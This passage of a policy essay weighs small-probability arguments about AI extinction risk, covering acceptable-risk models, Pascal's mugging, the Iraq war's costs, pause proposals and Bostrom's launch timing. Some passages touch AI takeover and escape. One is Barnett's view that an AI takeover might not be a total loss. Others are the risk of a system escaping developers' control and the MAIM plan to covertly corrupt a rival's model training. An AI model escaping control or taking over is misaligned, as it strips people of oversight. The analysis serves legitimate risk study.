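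That result depends on his assumption about how well spending works, which is also a guess. It could easily understate what the first few billion dollars would achieve, since researchers would still be trying the most promising ideas. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said the United States should spend at least one percent of its output, or more than $310 billion a year. Over ten years that comes to about $8,500 per American. If the risk is one percent, the spending is worthwhile only if it removes at least 8.5 percent of that risk. Nobody knows whether it would, but this is a more useful question than whether the risk is one percent or two.

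### How much risk are the benefits of AI worth?

A research budget takes money from other uses, while a permanent ban on advanced AI gives up any benefits the technology would have brought. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how large a chance of extinction people should accept in exchange for those benefits.

He begins with an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but has some chance of killing everyone each year it is used. From the value of a statistical life, he estimates that a year of an average American's life is worth about six years of that person's consumption. A one percent risk is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so people should use the AI. A 2 percent risk is as bad as losing 12 percent, so they should shut it down at once. Under Cheney's rule, people would have no reason to find out which of the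 two risks they faced.

At a one percent risk, how long they should use the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists call the *curvature of utility*. At a curvature of 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. They should then run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one in three chance of extinction. At a curvature of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with incomes up 57 percent and a total extinction risk of about 4 percent.

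The difference is so large because well-being has a ceiling at a curvature of 2. If an average American's well-being is now 6 units, infinite wealth would raise it only to 7. Someone offered infinite wealth immediately, with no other hope of getting richer, should accept at most a one in seven chance of death. But ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would eventually deliver much of that gain without the gamble, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7 percent. If AI brought growth of 10 percent a year instead of infinite wealth, the acceptable risk would be 4.9 percent.

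Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a similar question and get a much stricter answer. They suppose that AI would take control of the economy and raise growth from 1.75 percent to 30 percent a year, unless its goals were wrong, in which case everyone would die immediately. With a curvature of 1.5, which they consider realistic, they conclude that people should develop such AI only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28 percent.

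| Curvature of utility | Highest acceptable risk, Jones | The same, if AI also halves the death rate | Highest acceptable risk, Growiec and Prettner |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 35% | 57% | 45% |
| 1.5 | not given | not given | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | not given |

At a curvature of 1, the two models roughly agree. At 2, their answers differ by a factor of several thousand, mostly because they assume different values of life. Growiec and Prettner don't base their value on what people pay for safety. At a curvature of 1.5, their figures imply that a year of life is worth more than 400 years of consumption, compared with six for Jones. People who valued life that highly would gain almost nothing from getting richer. Using Jones's value in their formula raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. Their result therefore only weakly supports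 the claim that a one percent chance of extinction is enough to rule out advanced AI.

Growiec and Prettner also estimate what people would pay for safety if AI took control anyway. Suppose there were a one percent chance of immediate extinction and, failing that, a one percent chance of extinction 50 years later. Even with a curvature of 1, people would give up at least 10 percent of their consumption every year, forever, to eliminate both risks. Growiec and Prettner connect this case with Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who puts p(doom) below 0.01 percent. But their calculation assumes that AI has already taken control, which LeCun thinks very unlikely, so its extinction risk of about 2 percent is much higher than his estimate. People would also be giving up that much consumption to eliminate the risk entirely, and would give up much less for a program that removed a tenth of it.

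### Longer lives and later dates

Jones's figures change most when they include medical advances. If AI also halved the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk at a curvature of 2 would rise from 4.9 percent to 29 percent. The risk rises this much because a second century of life may be worth about as much as the first, whereas extra wealth is worth much less to people who are already rich.

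Discounting, the practice of counting later benefits for less, can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI brings only wealth, people who care more about the distant future should accept less risk, because they have more to lose. In the most cautious version that Jones reports, the limit is 0.9 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, the same concern for the future raises the limit above 90 percent, because later generations would live longer too.

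In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) also finds that high risks are often worth taking if we count only people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The comparison is reasonable if superintelligence would greatly extend people's lives. If it would mainly make them richer, Jones's lower figures are a better guide.

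Jones compares using AI with never using it, but notes that it may be best to delay until people can make it safer. Houlden's extension of *The A.I. Dilemma* allows for economic growth without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk. It also adds the option of pausing to work on safety. People who would rightly take a 4 percent risk if the alternative were a permanent ban might still prefer to wait five years and take a 2 percent risk.

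### A budget and a ban at the same one percent

If the chance of extinction is one percent, Jones's figures for a curvature of 2 justify a $10 billion research program that removes even a small part of the risk. They don't justify a permanent ban, because they imply that people should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent for the growth alone, and more if AI would also cure diseases. The ban's C also has to include the dangers of enforcing it on countries that don't want it.

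If r is low enough, a policy may not be worth adopting, however high p is. Suppose a small country outlaws the training of powerful AI, and its few developers move across the border and continue their work. The law might remove a millionth of the risk. Even if extinction were otherwise certain, that would save only 8,200 lives on average. If the law also kept hospitals from using tools that would have saved 10,000 patients, it would do more harm than good.

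## Does the argument justify too much?

Anyone who accepts Cheney's rule for the Pakistani scientists has to accept it in other cases with the same odds and stakes, and some of those cases may be good reasons to reject it. In his London Review of Books essay, Waldron applied the rule to torture. Many opponents of torture make an exception for the *ticking bomb* case, in which a prisoner knows the location of a nuclear device that will soon explode, and only torture will make him reveal it in time to save hundreds of thousands of people.

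Waldron objects that interrogators would almost never know that the bomb exists, that this prisoner knows where it is, and that they can reach it in time if he talks. Under Cheney's rule they don't need to know any of this, because a one percent chance that the whole story is true counts as a certainty when they choose what to do. Suppose they think each condition has a 22 percent chance of holding, independently of the others. The chance that all three hold is 0.22 × 0.22 × 0.22, or just over one percent. The doctrine would then permit torture even though the interrogators thought every part of the story was probably false. If they tortured 100 such prisoners, about 99 would have nothing to say that could stop a bomb. Waldron gives this as one reason why some people refuse to discuss ticking bombs at all.

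The ordinary test doesn't rule out torture either. If a bomb would kill 500,000 people and torture would always stop it, then torturing a prisoner on a one percent chance would save 5,000 lives on average. People who still think it wrong must have another reason. They may doubt that torture works, which lowers r. A reader named Gordon Ross wrote in to ask whether anyone knew of a real case in which it had stopped a ticking bomb. Or they may think that nobody may torture a prisoner, however many lives it would save. Waldron's example therefore counts against anyone who would settle such cases by numbers alone, and most heavily against Cheney's rule, which inflates the expected number of lives saved a hundredfold.

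### Soldiers in Grand Central Station

Waldron's other example comes from Suskind's book. American computers were searching emails and phone calls for suspicious phrases, and officials suspected that al-Qaeda had responded by hiding messages in the pixels of photographs (steganography). Analysts thought they had extracted the coordinates of targets such as the Statue of Liberty and Grand Central Station. The theory was improbable, but at various times in 2003 the government filled Grand Central with soldiers and repeatedly raised the public threat level from yellow to orange. Waldron writes that the hidden messages turned out to be imaginary, like the patterns that the mathematician John Nash, in the film *A Beautiful Mind*, saw in magazine articles when he was ill. Nash had "no way of ordering priorities", and Waldron thinks the same was true of American homeland security.

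Suppose that officials face 100 independent threats, each with a one percent chance of being real. On average, one of them is real. The chance that at least one is real is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Under the doctrine, the government must mount 100 full responses. If it has only enough soldiers for ten stations, the doctrine doesn't help it choose between two equally valuable targets, even if one threat is much more likely than the other, because the doctrine treats both threats as certain.

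The 63 percent is also a reason not to dismiss the threats one at a time. If officials ignored all 100 because each would probably come to nothing, they would more likely than not miss a real attack. They would do better to look for measures that cover many threats at once, such as guarding the uranium and plutonium that any nuclear plot would need. They should also investigate the threats to learn where to send the soldiers.

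### Rival catastrophes

A small-chance argument about AI justifies too much if it relies only on a one percent chance and an enormous loss, because someone could also assign a one percent chance to an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war, or a permanent tyranny. If one percent is enough to justify a worldwide halt to AI, however much harm the halt does, it is also enough to justify closing every laboratory that studies viruses, including those that develop vaccines. The argument could even contradict itself, because a worldwide halt needs inspectors with the power to enforce it. If there were a one percent chance of that power growing into a permanent tyranny, the same reasoning would both require the halt and forbid it.

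The ordinary test avoids this by comparing what each precaution would achieve. Suppose a government has $10 billion to spend on one of three dangers, with these invented numbers:

| Danger | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Share of risk removed | Average lives saved | Lives saved if p is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by AI | 1% | 8.2 billion | 0.1% | 82,000 | 8.2 million |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 2 billion | 0.2% | 160,000 | 4 million |
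| Engineered pandemic | 10% | 500 million | 1% | 500,000 | 5 million |

The pandemic program would save the most lives on average and the AI program the fewest, but setting every probability to 1 puts the AI program first. Doing so would not change the order if all three dangers were equally likely.

AI would rank first if the $10 billion removed one percent of the AI risk instead of 0.1 percent, because the money would then save 820,000 lives on average. A permanent tyranny is harder to rank because it might not kill many people, so officials would first have to decide how bad life under it would be compared with death. Governments also don't usually have to pick only one danger. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package covered pandemics, nuclear war and AI together. Supporters of AI safety can accept that other catastrophes deserve the same treatment, as long as they don't claim that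 a one percent chance is enough to determine what that treatment should be.

Ozy Brennan's essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* has a good answer to the worry that the list of rivals never ends, since any new technology could conceivably kill everyone. People working on electric airplanes, sodium-ion batteries or malaria vaccines would find it absurd to be asked whether their technology might do that. The engineers who would say yes work on nuclear bombs and bioengineering, which Brennan thinks governments should carefully regulate. Brennan's own estimate of the chance of extinction is only about one percent over the next ten years, which is unusually low among people who worry about AI, and the essay calls for heavy-handed oversight on that basis. But it goes too far in adding that people should develop a technology freely only if they know for certain that it won't cause extinction.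 Taken literally, that rule would put every new technology back on the list.

### Pascal's mugging

The list gets much longer if even absurdly small probabilities count. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, named this problem in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless he gets five dollars. In this notation, 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below, and 3^^^^3 is far larger than that.

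The stranger is almost certainly lying. But he can write an enormous number in a few characters, so he can increase the size of the threat much faster than his victim can reasonably lower its probability. Anyone who multiplies the two will conclude that it is worth paying the five dollars. Yudkowsky didn't think people should pay, and wrote that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality. He worried that an AI designed to follow such calculations strictly would have no such check, and he admitted that he had no satisfactory solution.

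Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, retold the problem as a dialogue in which a mugger, having forgotten his gun, has to talk Pascal out of his wallet. He offers to return tomorrow with ten times what is in it. Pascal puts the chance that he will keep his word at one in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal sensibly replies that a larger sum makes the promise less believable. The mugger then claims magic powers and asks how likely he is to deliver on any promise at all, however extravagant. One in 10 quadrillion, says Pascal. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so his average gain is

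(1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99 days

and he hands it over.

The mugger in Pascal's mugging wins because he can name the prize after he hears the probability. People who warn about AI can't raise the stakes this way if they count only the 8.2 billion people now alive. A one in 10 quadrillion chance of losing all of them is an expected loss of less than a millionth of a life, which is too small to justify handing over a wallet.

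The argument can justify acting on far smaller chances if we also count everyone who might live in the future. Brennan describes people who reason that the future may hold septillions of beings, so even a one in a sextillion chance of helping them matters more than anything else. (A septillion is a thousand sextillion, so such a chance would help 1,000 beings on average.) In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger in a quiet pub wants someone to buy him a pint. He appeals to the tiny chance that an everyday action changes the future of humanity, rather than to magic. At such odds the calculation is worthless in practice. Brennan points out that the option that looks best is often the one whose value people have overestimated most, and this danger grows as the estimates get more speculative.

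Price concedes that his principle, that a bigger disaster deserves attention at a lower probability, might forbid almost anything if the claimed disaster were big enough. But he thinks this objection hardly applies to AI, where the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström is wary of calling the risk "nonzero", because people hear "very small". He estimates it at around 10 percent over the next hundred years. The objection applies more strongly to arguments that need only a probability above zero, like the one Druzin and colleagues make for a legal duty to regulate AI.

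### One percent and one in a trillion

One percent is an ordinary probability. Brennan notes that it is about the share of people who have red hair. A one percent chance of losing a $300,000 house is an expected loss of $3,000, and many homeowners would pay that much to insure against it. If the chance were one in a trillion, the expected loss would be $0.0000003, which is too small for an insurer to collect as a premium.

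Gregory Lewis, who works on catastrophic risks, argues in *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* that people sensibly guard against dangers far less likely than one percent. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, so the chance of a failure on a typical flight is roughly one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. Pilots still practice for it in simulators and plan for it before every takeoff. Fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash caused by engine failure. Lewis suggests that nobody should call an argument a Pascal's mugging when the probability involved is one in a million or higher.

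The argument doesn't imply that a one in a million chance justifies any sacrifice, however large. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* criticizes philosophers who draw that sort of conclusion from the fact that people wear seat belts. A driver's lifetime chance of dying in a crash is about one in 100, and wearing a seat belt is a very small sacrifice to reduce it. Training pilots is also a small sacrifice compared with grounding every plane.

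A commenter on Lewis's post adds that the evidence for a probability matters as well as its size. If astronomers had good models showing that a new telescope had a one in a trillion chance of averting extinction, people could reasonably use that figure, whereas the figure in a mugging is made up. The one percent for AI is large enough to take seriously, but the evidence for it is nowhere near as good as the astronomers' would be. Lewis would lower a doubtful estimate to account for this, perhaps by several factors of ten, and then take the lower number at face value.

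### The chance of making a difference

Price's reply to the mugging objection is incomplete, because a large danger can be almost impossible to prevent. Elliott Thornley, Shulman's co-author, gives an example in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*. God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in return for a wallet. He insists that this can't be a Pascal's mugging, because the chance of hell is 50 percent. Nobody should give him the wallet, because the chance that doing so would prevent hell is practically zero.

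In the ordinary test, the chance of catastrophe is p and the chance that an action averts it is p × r, where r is the share of the risk the action removes. People who answer the charge of Pascal's mugging by citing a high p(doom) have given only p. Commenters replied to Thornley that the argument is usually about what governments should do, and that the world's governments can probably do something about the danger if it is large. Thornley agreed. That assumption is much less safe for a small country whose developers can move across the border. If a law there removed a millionth of a one percent risk, it would have a one in 100 million chance of averting extinction.

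Thornley thinks an individual's chance of making a difference is high enough, because almost anyone is within about four acquaintances of a president or the head of an AI company. This is weak evidence of influence, since it is also true of people who have none. One commenter makes a better argument, that small contributions add up. Suppose 10,000 researchers together lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the reduction Gowers considered. On average, each lowers it by one in ten million, which is equivalent to saving 820 lives. So a tiny individual chance is no reason to stay out of the field if the group's chance is substantial. But if the group will achieve nothing, the argument fails however likely the disaster is.

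### Can people ignore very small probabilities?

One in ten million is below Lewis's one in a million. If each of the 10,000 researchers rounded it down to zero, they would all stop working, and about 8.2 million fewer lives would be saved on average. Yet some philosophers think that people should round very small probabilities down. Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), proposes treating them as zero no matter how much is at stake, which defeats the mugger's argument. The idea goes back to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1714.

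Ignoring small risks is also a problem because people can divide a risk into pieces as small as they like. By Lewis's rough estimate, someone who crosses a road without looking has about an eight in a million chance of serious injury. A person who ignored risks that small and crossed once a day for 60 years would have about a 16 percent chance of serious injury. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who ignore small risks will not care whether they take a small risk or a much smaller one. Cheney's rule has the same fault with larger risks, because it calls for the same response to a one percent chance as to a 90 percent chance.

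Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* takes the opposite view. In one of his examples, a donor can give $2,000 either to a charity that will certainly save someone from malaria or to physics research with a minute chance of making astronomically many happy lives possible. Fanaticism is the view that the minute chance is better if the possible gain is large enough. Wilkinson accepts it because he thinks the alternatives are worse. People who reject it may have to accept, for instance, that the right choice today depends on what happened in ancient Egypt, which no choice today can affect.

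Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why it is so hard to find a comfortable position on tiny chances of enormous value. In their example, a dying woman has a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999 × 0.999, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and barely lowers the chance of getting them, so each seems well worth making. After 50,000 trades, her ticket has less than a one in 10^21 chance of working, and she almost certainly dies that night.

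Beckstead and Thomas call a theory *reckless* if it requires a person to accept every trade in a series where each trade slightly lowers the odds of winning a prize but greatly increases the prize. A *timid* theory lets her stop somewhere, but it implies that a minute drop in the odds can outweigh any increase in the prize. The only other alternative is to deny that if B is better than A, and C is better than B, then C is better than A. They find recklessness and timidity both hard to believe and don't claim to have solved the paradox.

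Most decisions about a one percent danger don't require solving the paradox, because supporters of a precaution can often defend it by counting only people alive today, as Shulman and Thornley did. The paradox is a serious problem for people who would spend money on a one in a trillion chance of securing an immense future.

### Is ruin different?

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, thinks people shouldn't rely on averages when a single loss would rule out any further bets. In *Skin in the Game* (2018), he compares 100 people who each spend a day at a casino with one person who goes for 100 days in a row. If the 28th visitor goes bust, the 29th can still play, but a lone gambler who goes bust on day 28 can't play again. Humanity is in the lone gambler's position. At a one percent risk of extinction each year, the chance of extinction within a century is 63 percent,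 the same as the chance that at least one of the 100 terrorist threats is real. Within 500 years it is more than 99 percent.

Taleb and four co-authors applied this reasoning to genetically modified crops in a 2014 paper on the precautionary principle. They argued that nobody should take an action suspected of risking global ruin unless they are nearly certain it is safe, even if its benefits look larger than its expected harm. They did not extend the rule to local dangers, such as crossing a road, which can kill a pedestrian but does not threaten the species. Their principle is narrower than Cheney's because it would not cover a nuclear bomb in one city, which would be horrific but which the country would survive.

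The argument is strongest against repeated risks. If companies ran a one percent risk once, by building superintelligence, and the danger then passed, the total risk would stay at one percent. If the risk began at one percent and halved every year, the total would never reach two percent. But if a company released a more powerful and equally risky model each year, the total would keep growing.

The main objection to Taleb's rule is that every course of action, including a ban on AI, has some chance of ending in ruin. Sunstein makes a similar objection to the precautionary principle. Suppose that advanced AI had a one percent chance of causing extinction, but that without it there was a two percent chance of extinction from a pandemic that AI would have prevented. A rule against any risk of ruin would forbid both building the AI and banning it. A person who cared only about avoiding ruin would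 build it, but would need both probabilities to know that.

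## What if the precaution brings dangers of its own?

Acting against a danger and leaving it alone can both be deadly, and Stern and Wiener have a method for choosing between them. They call the danger that officials want to reduce the *target risk*, and any new danger that a measure creates a *countervailing risk*. A measure is worth taking if

reduction in target risk + side benefits > cost + countervailing risks

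The reduction in target risk is the p × r × L of the ordinary test. The other three terms are parts of C, with the side benefits subtracted. The arithmetic is the same, but officials who have to fill in all four terms are less likely to count a measure's financial cost while overlooking the people it might kill.

Some precautions can either reduce or increase other dangers. Airport screening reduces road deaths if it makes people feel safer about flying, so that fewer of them drive, but increases road deaths if it makes the lines so long that people drive instead.

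A precaution's net effect is harder to estimate when people react to it. When governments put concrete barriers around their embassies, terrorists built bigger bombs, whereas reinforcing a building doesn't make the next earthquake stronger. Israel stopped demolishing the homes of Palestinian militants' relatives after its own analysts found that the demolitions inspired more terrorism.

A precaution may do more harm than good even when the danger is real. Stern and Wiener complain that people argued about Iraq, and argue about global warming, as if the only question were whether the danger is real.

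### What the Iraq war cost

The Bush administration's main reason for invading Iraq in 2003 was to remove weapons of mass destruction, and Iraq turned out to have none. Stern and Wiener think it plausible that the war did nothing to reduce the risk it targeted, and also that it increased that risk. Before the war, the former CIA analyst Kenneth Pollack had argued that the choice was between a destructive war now and an unimaginably destructive one later, once Saddam Hussein had a nuclear weapon. He could have been right even though Iraq had no such weapons in 2003. But the same argument would justify an attack on any country whose future plans someone could guess at.

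The largest side benefit was the removal of a murderous dictator. In 2003 the economist Steven Davis and his colleagues estimated that this would save 10,000 to 20,000 Iraqi lives a year. They also expected the war to cost $125 billion and kill about 35,000 people over 30 years. According to a later study that Stern and Wiener cite, the war had already cost more than twice that much and killed about 32,000 people by 2005.

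In *Blood and Treasure*, a more recent paper from Brown University's Costs of War project, Crawford (2023) expects the wars in Iraq and Syria to cost the United States $2.89 trillion, including veterans' medical care until 2050, and puts the deaths at more than half a million. In Iraq alone, according to the project's *Human Cost of Post-9/11 Wars*, the violence directly killed roughly 280,000 to 315,000 people between March 2003 and March 2023. That range includes people killed by every side but not those who died because the war had wrecked hospitals and water supplies.

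Someone who accepts the Davis estimate could reply that 20 more years of Saddam's rule would have killed 200,000 to 400,000 people, about as many as the war did. But Davis and his colleagues extrapolated from deaths in the previous two decades. Many of those deaths came from the Iran–Iraq war, which had ended in 1988, and from international sanctions, which governments could have eased without invading. The estimate also assumes that whatever followed Saddam would kill nobody.

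The countervailing risks Stern and Wiener list include easier recruiting for al-Qaeda, a divided NATO, and an American army too busy to deal with Iran or North Korea. They also worry that other countries will disbelieve the next warning about such weapons, even though that warning may be true.

One of these risks, that Iraqi weapons would be hidden or passed to terrorists, would have been worse if Cheney had been right about Iraq. The United States and Britain took months to prepare the invasion, which gave Iraqi officials time to do either. Looters did take 380 tons of high explosives that international inspectors had sealed and had warned the Americans to guard. If Iraq had possessed nuclear or biological weapons, they could have disappeared in the same way. A higher probability of the threat raises the benefit of a precaution, but it can also raise the risk that the precaution creates.

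Officials could have foreseen much of this. Nordhaus had published his estimate of up to $1.9 trillion before the war. The president's economic adviser, Lawrence Lindsey, predicted $100 billion to $200 billion and apparently lost his job for saying so in public. The governments that invaded Iraq had time for analysis, because they spent months on diplomacy first. In some emergencies analysis does waste time, as advocates of quick action often say.

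### Did the one percent doctrine cause the war?

Suskind thinks the doctrine guided American policy for years, and the public case for the invasion often resembled it. Bush said in 2002 that the country could not wait for certainty, because the "smoking gun" might turn out to be a mushroom cloud. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, had worried about such weapons before September 11, but said that afterward "you have to change your mindset". The journalist James Fallows found no evidence that Bush and his closest advisers ever talked systematically about what they would give up by invading. If they never did, it may be because they treated the threat as certain, or because they had already decided on war for another reason.

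Other evidence counts against the doctrine as the reason for the Iraq war. In his sentence about the mushroom cloud, Bush said that Americans faced "clear evidence of peril". He was claiming that the danger was well established, not that a one percent chance was enough. The doctrine also can't explain why the United States chose Iraq. Iran and North Korea were closer to having usable weapons, and Pakistan already had the bomb and the scientists who had met bin Laden.

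The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Stern and Wiener quote, thought the danger from Iraq was too remote to justify the war even if the inflated estimates of its weapons had been right. He thought the war made sense only as part of a larger project to spread democracy in the Middle East. The two governments did emphasize democracy much more after the invasion than before, which could mean either that it had been their real aim or that they needed a new justification. But the wish to remove Saddam was older than the doctrine, since a 1998 law had already made it American policy to support efforts to overthrow him.

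Most likely, officials had other reasons to want Saddam gone, and the fear behind the doctrine made weak evidence seem sufficient. A rule that would justify action against half a dozen countries lets a government pick the one it already wanted to attack. AI policy has a milder version of this problem, because a company that wants to hold back a competitor, or a government that wants to weaken a rival, can cite a small chance of extinction to justify doing so.

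### What would strict AI policy cost?

The best-known objection to slowing AI down is that people will die waiting for the medicines it would have produced. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day from disease, aging and other causes, or about 62 million a year. A year's pause would cause that many deaths only if AI could end nearly all death almost immediately. But if AI would prevent even one death in 60, a year's delay would mean about a million more deaths. People would also give up the economic growth that Jones tried to value.

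Strict policy could also concentrate power. Somebody would have to decide who may own large numbers of AI chips and inspect the buildings that house them. If governments banned private research but exempted their own laboratories, a few states would control the world's most powerful technology. If the safety rules were so expensive that only the largest companies could follow them, those companies would control it instead.

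Countries that ignored the rules might gain an advantage over those that obeyed. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think a voluntary moratorium would fail for this reason. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They point out that proposed moratoriums would often require countries to stop once AI can do something dangerous, such as hacking, but armed forces want AI that can hack. Each country would suspect the others of continuing in secret, and none could check.

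Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that societies usually regulate technology too heavily, so anyone who campaigns for more regulation is likely to push governments further past the right amount. If he is correct, advocates should judge the policy that governments would probably adopt, which may be much stricter than the one they asked for. He also thinks that AI systems with goals of their own could matter morally as much as people do, so he has less reason than most to see an AI takeover as a total loss.

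A careful policy can avoid some of these harms. Scher and colleagues would stop dangerous advances but let people keep using existing AI. A hospital could go on reading X-rays with the software it has, and patients would lose only the improvements that would have come later.

### Can people undo a pause?

Advocates of strict policy reply that governments can end a pause that turns out to be unnecessary, but nobody can undo an extinction. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has argued for years that AI development should slow down. Many people who feared that someone would build a machine that destroyed humanity wanted to build a safer one first. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) suggested that people should at least consider not building such machines while nobody knew how dangerous they were. In November 2026 she argued that regulating AI too much would do far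 less harm than regulating it too little.

She is right about the size of the two errors if the pause is short. Suppose each year of an unnecessary pause would cause a million deaths by delaying cures. Extinction would kill 8.2 billion people, 8,200 times as many. A one-year pause that was certain to prevent extinction would then be worthwhile if the chance of extinction was above one in 8,200.

But most pauses would remove only part of the risk, and some would last much longer than a year. The table shows how likely extinction must be for a pause to save more lives than are lost because of it.

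| Pause | Lives lost by waiting | Break-even chance if it removes all the risk | Break-even chance if it removes a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year, AI would save 1 million lives a year | 1 million | 0.012% | 0.12% |
| 50 years, AI would save 1 million lives a year | 50 million | 0.6% | 6% |
| One year, AI would prevent nearly all deaths | 62 million | 0.76% | 7.6% |

At a one percent chance of extinction, the one-year pause in the top row passes easily, even if it removes only a tenth of the risk. The other two pass only if they remove most of it. So the difference between the two errors is a strong argument for a short pause, but a much weaker one for a halt lasting decades.

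A pause could also do permanent harm, since ending it wouldn't bring back patients who died during it or soldiers who died enforcing it. Governments may not want to end it, because the officials who run the inspections will have jobs to protect and perhaps nobody will be able to show that AI has become safe. Bostrom observes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, although they seem to want people to build superintelligence eventually.

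MIRI's allies have left some room to change course. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes many of its numerical limits as guesses that need further study. It adds that countries might prefer to start with smaller steps that don't yet shut down AI research.

Some people accept the case for a pause but want to save it for later. They expect that more advanced AI would help with safety research during the pause, that the public will tolerate only a few months of it, and that a pause with no visible disaster to justify it would provoke a backlash. *AI pause the case for ASAP* questions all three expectations. An obvious weakness of waiting is that someone has to recognize the last safe moment before it passes. But the worry about a backlash is reasonable. Stern and Wiener had the same worry about Iraq, that a false alarm could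 lead people to ignore a true one.

### Bostrom's case for accepting some risk

Bostrom thinks people underestimate the cost of waiting. He begins by supposing that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about another 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that it kills everyone at once. Building it immediately, rather than never, raises average life expectancy if

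(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

It doesn't follow that people should accept a 97 percent risk of immediate death. A 3 percent chance of living for 1,400 years makes up for that risk only if the last of those centuries is worth as much as the next few decades. Bostrom then considers models in which extra years count for less, and finds that high risks are still often worth taking.

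Few people want to choose between now and never, so he also asks how long to wait if research is making AI safer. The answer depends on how fast the research goes, and both fast and slow progress favor launching early. A simplified version shows why. If successful AI would prevent nearly all deaths, each year of waiting costs 62 million lives, or 0.76 percent of the population. Waiting another year makes sense only if it lowers the chance of extinction by about that many percentage points. Suppose the chance starts at 20 percent:

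- If research halves the danger every year, people should wait about four years. By then the chance is 1.25 percent, and another year would remove only 0.6 points.
- If research removes a tenth of the remaining danger every year, they should wait about ten years.
- If research removes a hundredth of it every year, they should not wait at all, because the first year would remove only 0.2 points.

If the chance of extinction starts at one percent, people deciding when to launch an AI should not wait a year even for research that would halve the risk, because removing half a percentage point of risk would save fewer lives on average than a year's delay would lose. In Bostrom's model, too, people facing a low risk should usually launch as soon as possible, and at higher risks the best delay is mostly less than ten years. He also finds cases where they should never launch because the danger is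 extreme and research barely reduces it.

His model probably makes waiting look deadlier than it is. It assumes that people die at a constant rate until superintelligence arrives. If they have 40 more years on average, that means 2.5 percent of them die each year, or about 205 million people, more than three times the actual number. Most people now alive are young enough to survive a delay of a few years.

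The larger limitation is that Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. He acknowledges that other important factors would affect the best timing, and he leaves the analysis that includes later generations for future work. In a 2003 paper he showed that, if those generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. Someone who wants humanity to continue can therefore accept all his arithmetic and still want to wait.

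Häggström, who puts the risk from AI at around 10 percent, finds the argument for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, so he stands to gain more than most people from an early cure for aging. But in *Full speed ahead* he worries that AI may kill him before he reaches 65.

In many cases, Bostrom favors developing very capable AI quickly and then pausing briefly before putting it fully to use, when researchers would have the actual system to study. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. His plan also requires developers to keep control of the system while they study it, so anyone who thinks it might escape at that stage would have to favor an earlier pause.

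### Sabotage and air strikes

The closest parallel to preventive war in AI policy is a threat to disable another country's AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear standoff of mutual assured destruction. If one superpower tried to build AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. The three authors say that countries are already close to this situation, because AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to defend, and they recommend preparing for it.

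They describe a series of increasingly aggressive steps, starting with spying on developers. The next step is covert sabotage, such as bribing an insider to tamper with a model, or corrupting its training so that it performs badly. They compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. After that come open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply, then physical attacks on data centers and power plants, and finally wider hostilities. They think physical attacks are "likely unnecessary", and want countries to improve their cyberattacks so that nobody has to resort to missiles.

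"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes threatening sabotage only against AI projects that could upset the balance of power, with inspections so that nobody attacks a building that just runs a chatbot. It also recommends putting large data centers far from cities and agreeing in advance on what each step of the escalation ladder means. Ideally, the threat would be enough, and no country would have to carry it out.

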